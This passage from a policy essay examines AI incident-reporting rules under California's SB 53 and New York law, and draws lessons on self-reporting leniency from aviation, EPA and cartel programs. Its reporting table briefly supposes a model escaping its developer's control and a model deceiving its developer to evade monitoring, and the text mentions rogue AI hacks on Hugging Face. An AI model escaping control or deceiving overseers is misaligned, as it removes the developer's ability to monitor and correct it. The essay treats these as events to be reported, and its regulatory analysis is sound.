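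The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the number of hours allowed. A developer in California might argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its internal investigation ended, perhaps weeks after the first alarm. In New York, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This wording is better because a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

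As the business groups objected, a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the first report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Both states let the developer amend the report later. A drafter could reassure companies further by stating that a correction is not evidence that the first report was dishonest.

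### Incidents that nobody has to report

The definition of a critical safety incident excludes many events that officials would want to know about. In 2025, California legislators narrowed some of its categories to events that cause actual harm, and New York uses the same definition.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Yes |
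| A model escapes, and staff stop it before it does any harm | No, unless it deceived them as described in the next row |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No |

The case in the first row is the most worrying, because whoever has the stolen weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it for years. A warning would be far less useful by the time the theft led to an injury.

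The attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to fix.

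Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

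A developer can volunteer a report of an event outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, but the law gives it little reason to. The public-records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a company can't be sure it protects a report of anything else. The state could fix this by extending the exemption to reports of near misses and promising not to base a fine on them.

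### Aviation

American aviation has used a promise like this for 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty even if the FAA later proves a violation. This doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to a pilot with another violation in the previous five years.

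NASA has received more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient and expect no punishment, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes. The FAA says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and it credits new aircraft, regulations, and a safety program that draws on voluntary reports. The effect of the reports is hard to separate from the other causes. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to file.

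The system would be harder to copy for AI because a report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies, whereas a pilot whose name is removed could be any of hundreds of thousands.

A separate FAA program for companies has a less reassuring record. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, which had made nearly 60,000 flights while the inspections were overdue. An FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying them for more than a week after the disclosure. Inspections found cracks in six of the planes. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million, after FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. A penalty discount should therefore depend on the company stopping the violation, and someone other than the official who deals with the company every day should confirm that it has.

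### Pollution and price-fixing

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Its penalties combine the money a company saved by breaking the rule with an additional amount as punishment. The EPA waives the additional amount if the company meets all of its conditions, and charges a quarter of it if the company found the violation by chance rather than through a regular audit. It can still collect what the company saved. In 1998, the telephone company GTE disclosed about 600 violations at 314 sites and paid $52,264, or roughly $87 per violation.

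GTE's violations were mostly failures to file notices and prepare spill plans, which seems typical of what companies disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found itself and concluded that companies mostly disclosed minor ones. A high number of self-reports may therefore not show that companies are disclosing serious problems, since an AI agency could receive dozens of reports about late documents and none about a dangerous test result.

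More encouragingly, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been planning to improve. Their earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or other enforcement. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which a penalty discount is worth nothing to a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

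The largest measured effects come from price-fixing. In 1993 the US Justice Department began automatically granting immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimated that leniency raised the rate at which cartels were detected by 62 percent and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59 percent. These figures depend on a mathematical model, since nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Cartel members also have a special reason to confess, because another member may do so first. An AI developer hiding a test result has no such partner, but its employees, contractors and outside evaluators know about the result. Rewarding them for reporting it would put similar pressure on the company.

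### Does leniency excuse recklessness?

Many people object that discounts let a company take a dangerous shortcut, confess and pay less than it deserves. Kaplow and Shavell's result only partly resolves this objection. A discount set their way leaves deterrence unchanged, so penalties that were too weak to prevent recklessness remain too weak. A larger discount would weaken deterrence. If the state charged $5 million for a confession instead of nearly $20 million, every company that could save between $5 million and $20 million by breaking the rule would now do so.

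Regulators usually reply by attaching conditions. The EPA's are typical:

- The company discloses the violation within 21 days of finding it, and before the agency or anyone else would probably have found it.
- It fixes the problem, normally within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another.
- It hasn't committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within the past three years.
- The violation caused no serious harm and created no imminent danger.
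- The company cooperates with the agency.

Most of these conditions would suit AI, but the one about harm would not work for critical safety incidents, most of which involve death or injury by definition. For these, the state has to rely on a firm duty to report and a large fine for failing to do so. A discount is more useful for near misses and for broken safety commitments that haven't hurt anyone yet.

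Denying leniency for deliberate violations, as the FAA does, seems fair, but it gives a company that knowingly broke a rule no reason to confess. If the violation is still endangering people, officials may prefer to offer a smaller penalty reduction so that they learn about it.

Making a company repay what it saved by breaking a rule is the best answer to the charge that leniency excuses recklessness, because the company can't profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. But repayment also makes confessing more expensive. Suppose the developer in the confidential-report example saved $40 million by skipping safeguards and must repay it whether it confesses or gets caught. Confessing then costs $50 million even if the state waives the whole fine, while hiding costs an average of $38 million (a 20% chance of losing $190 million). The fine for hiding would have to exceed $160 million to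 make confessing cheaper. A state that wants both repayment and confessions therefore needs fines far above those in SB 53, or much better detection.

The business groups that opposed SB 53's penalties asked for a period of at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation without paying a penalty. If this period applied even after the state had found the violation, a company would have no reason to come forward, because it could hide the violation and correct it only when caught. The same period would encourage honesty if the state offered it only to companies that reported themselves first.
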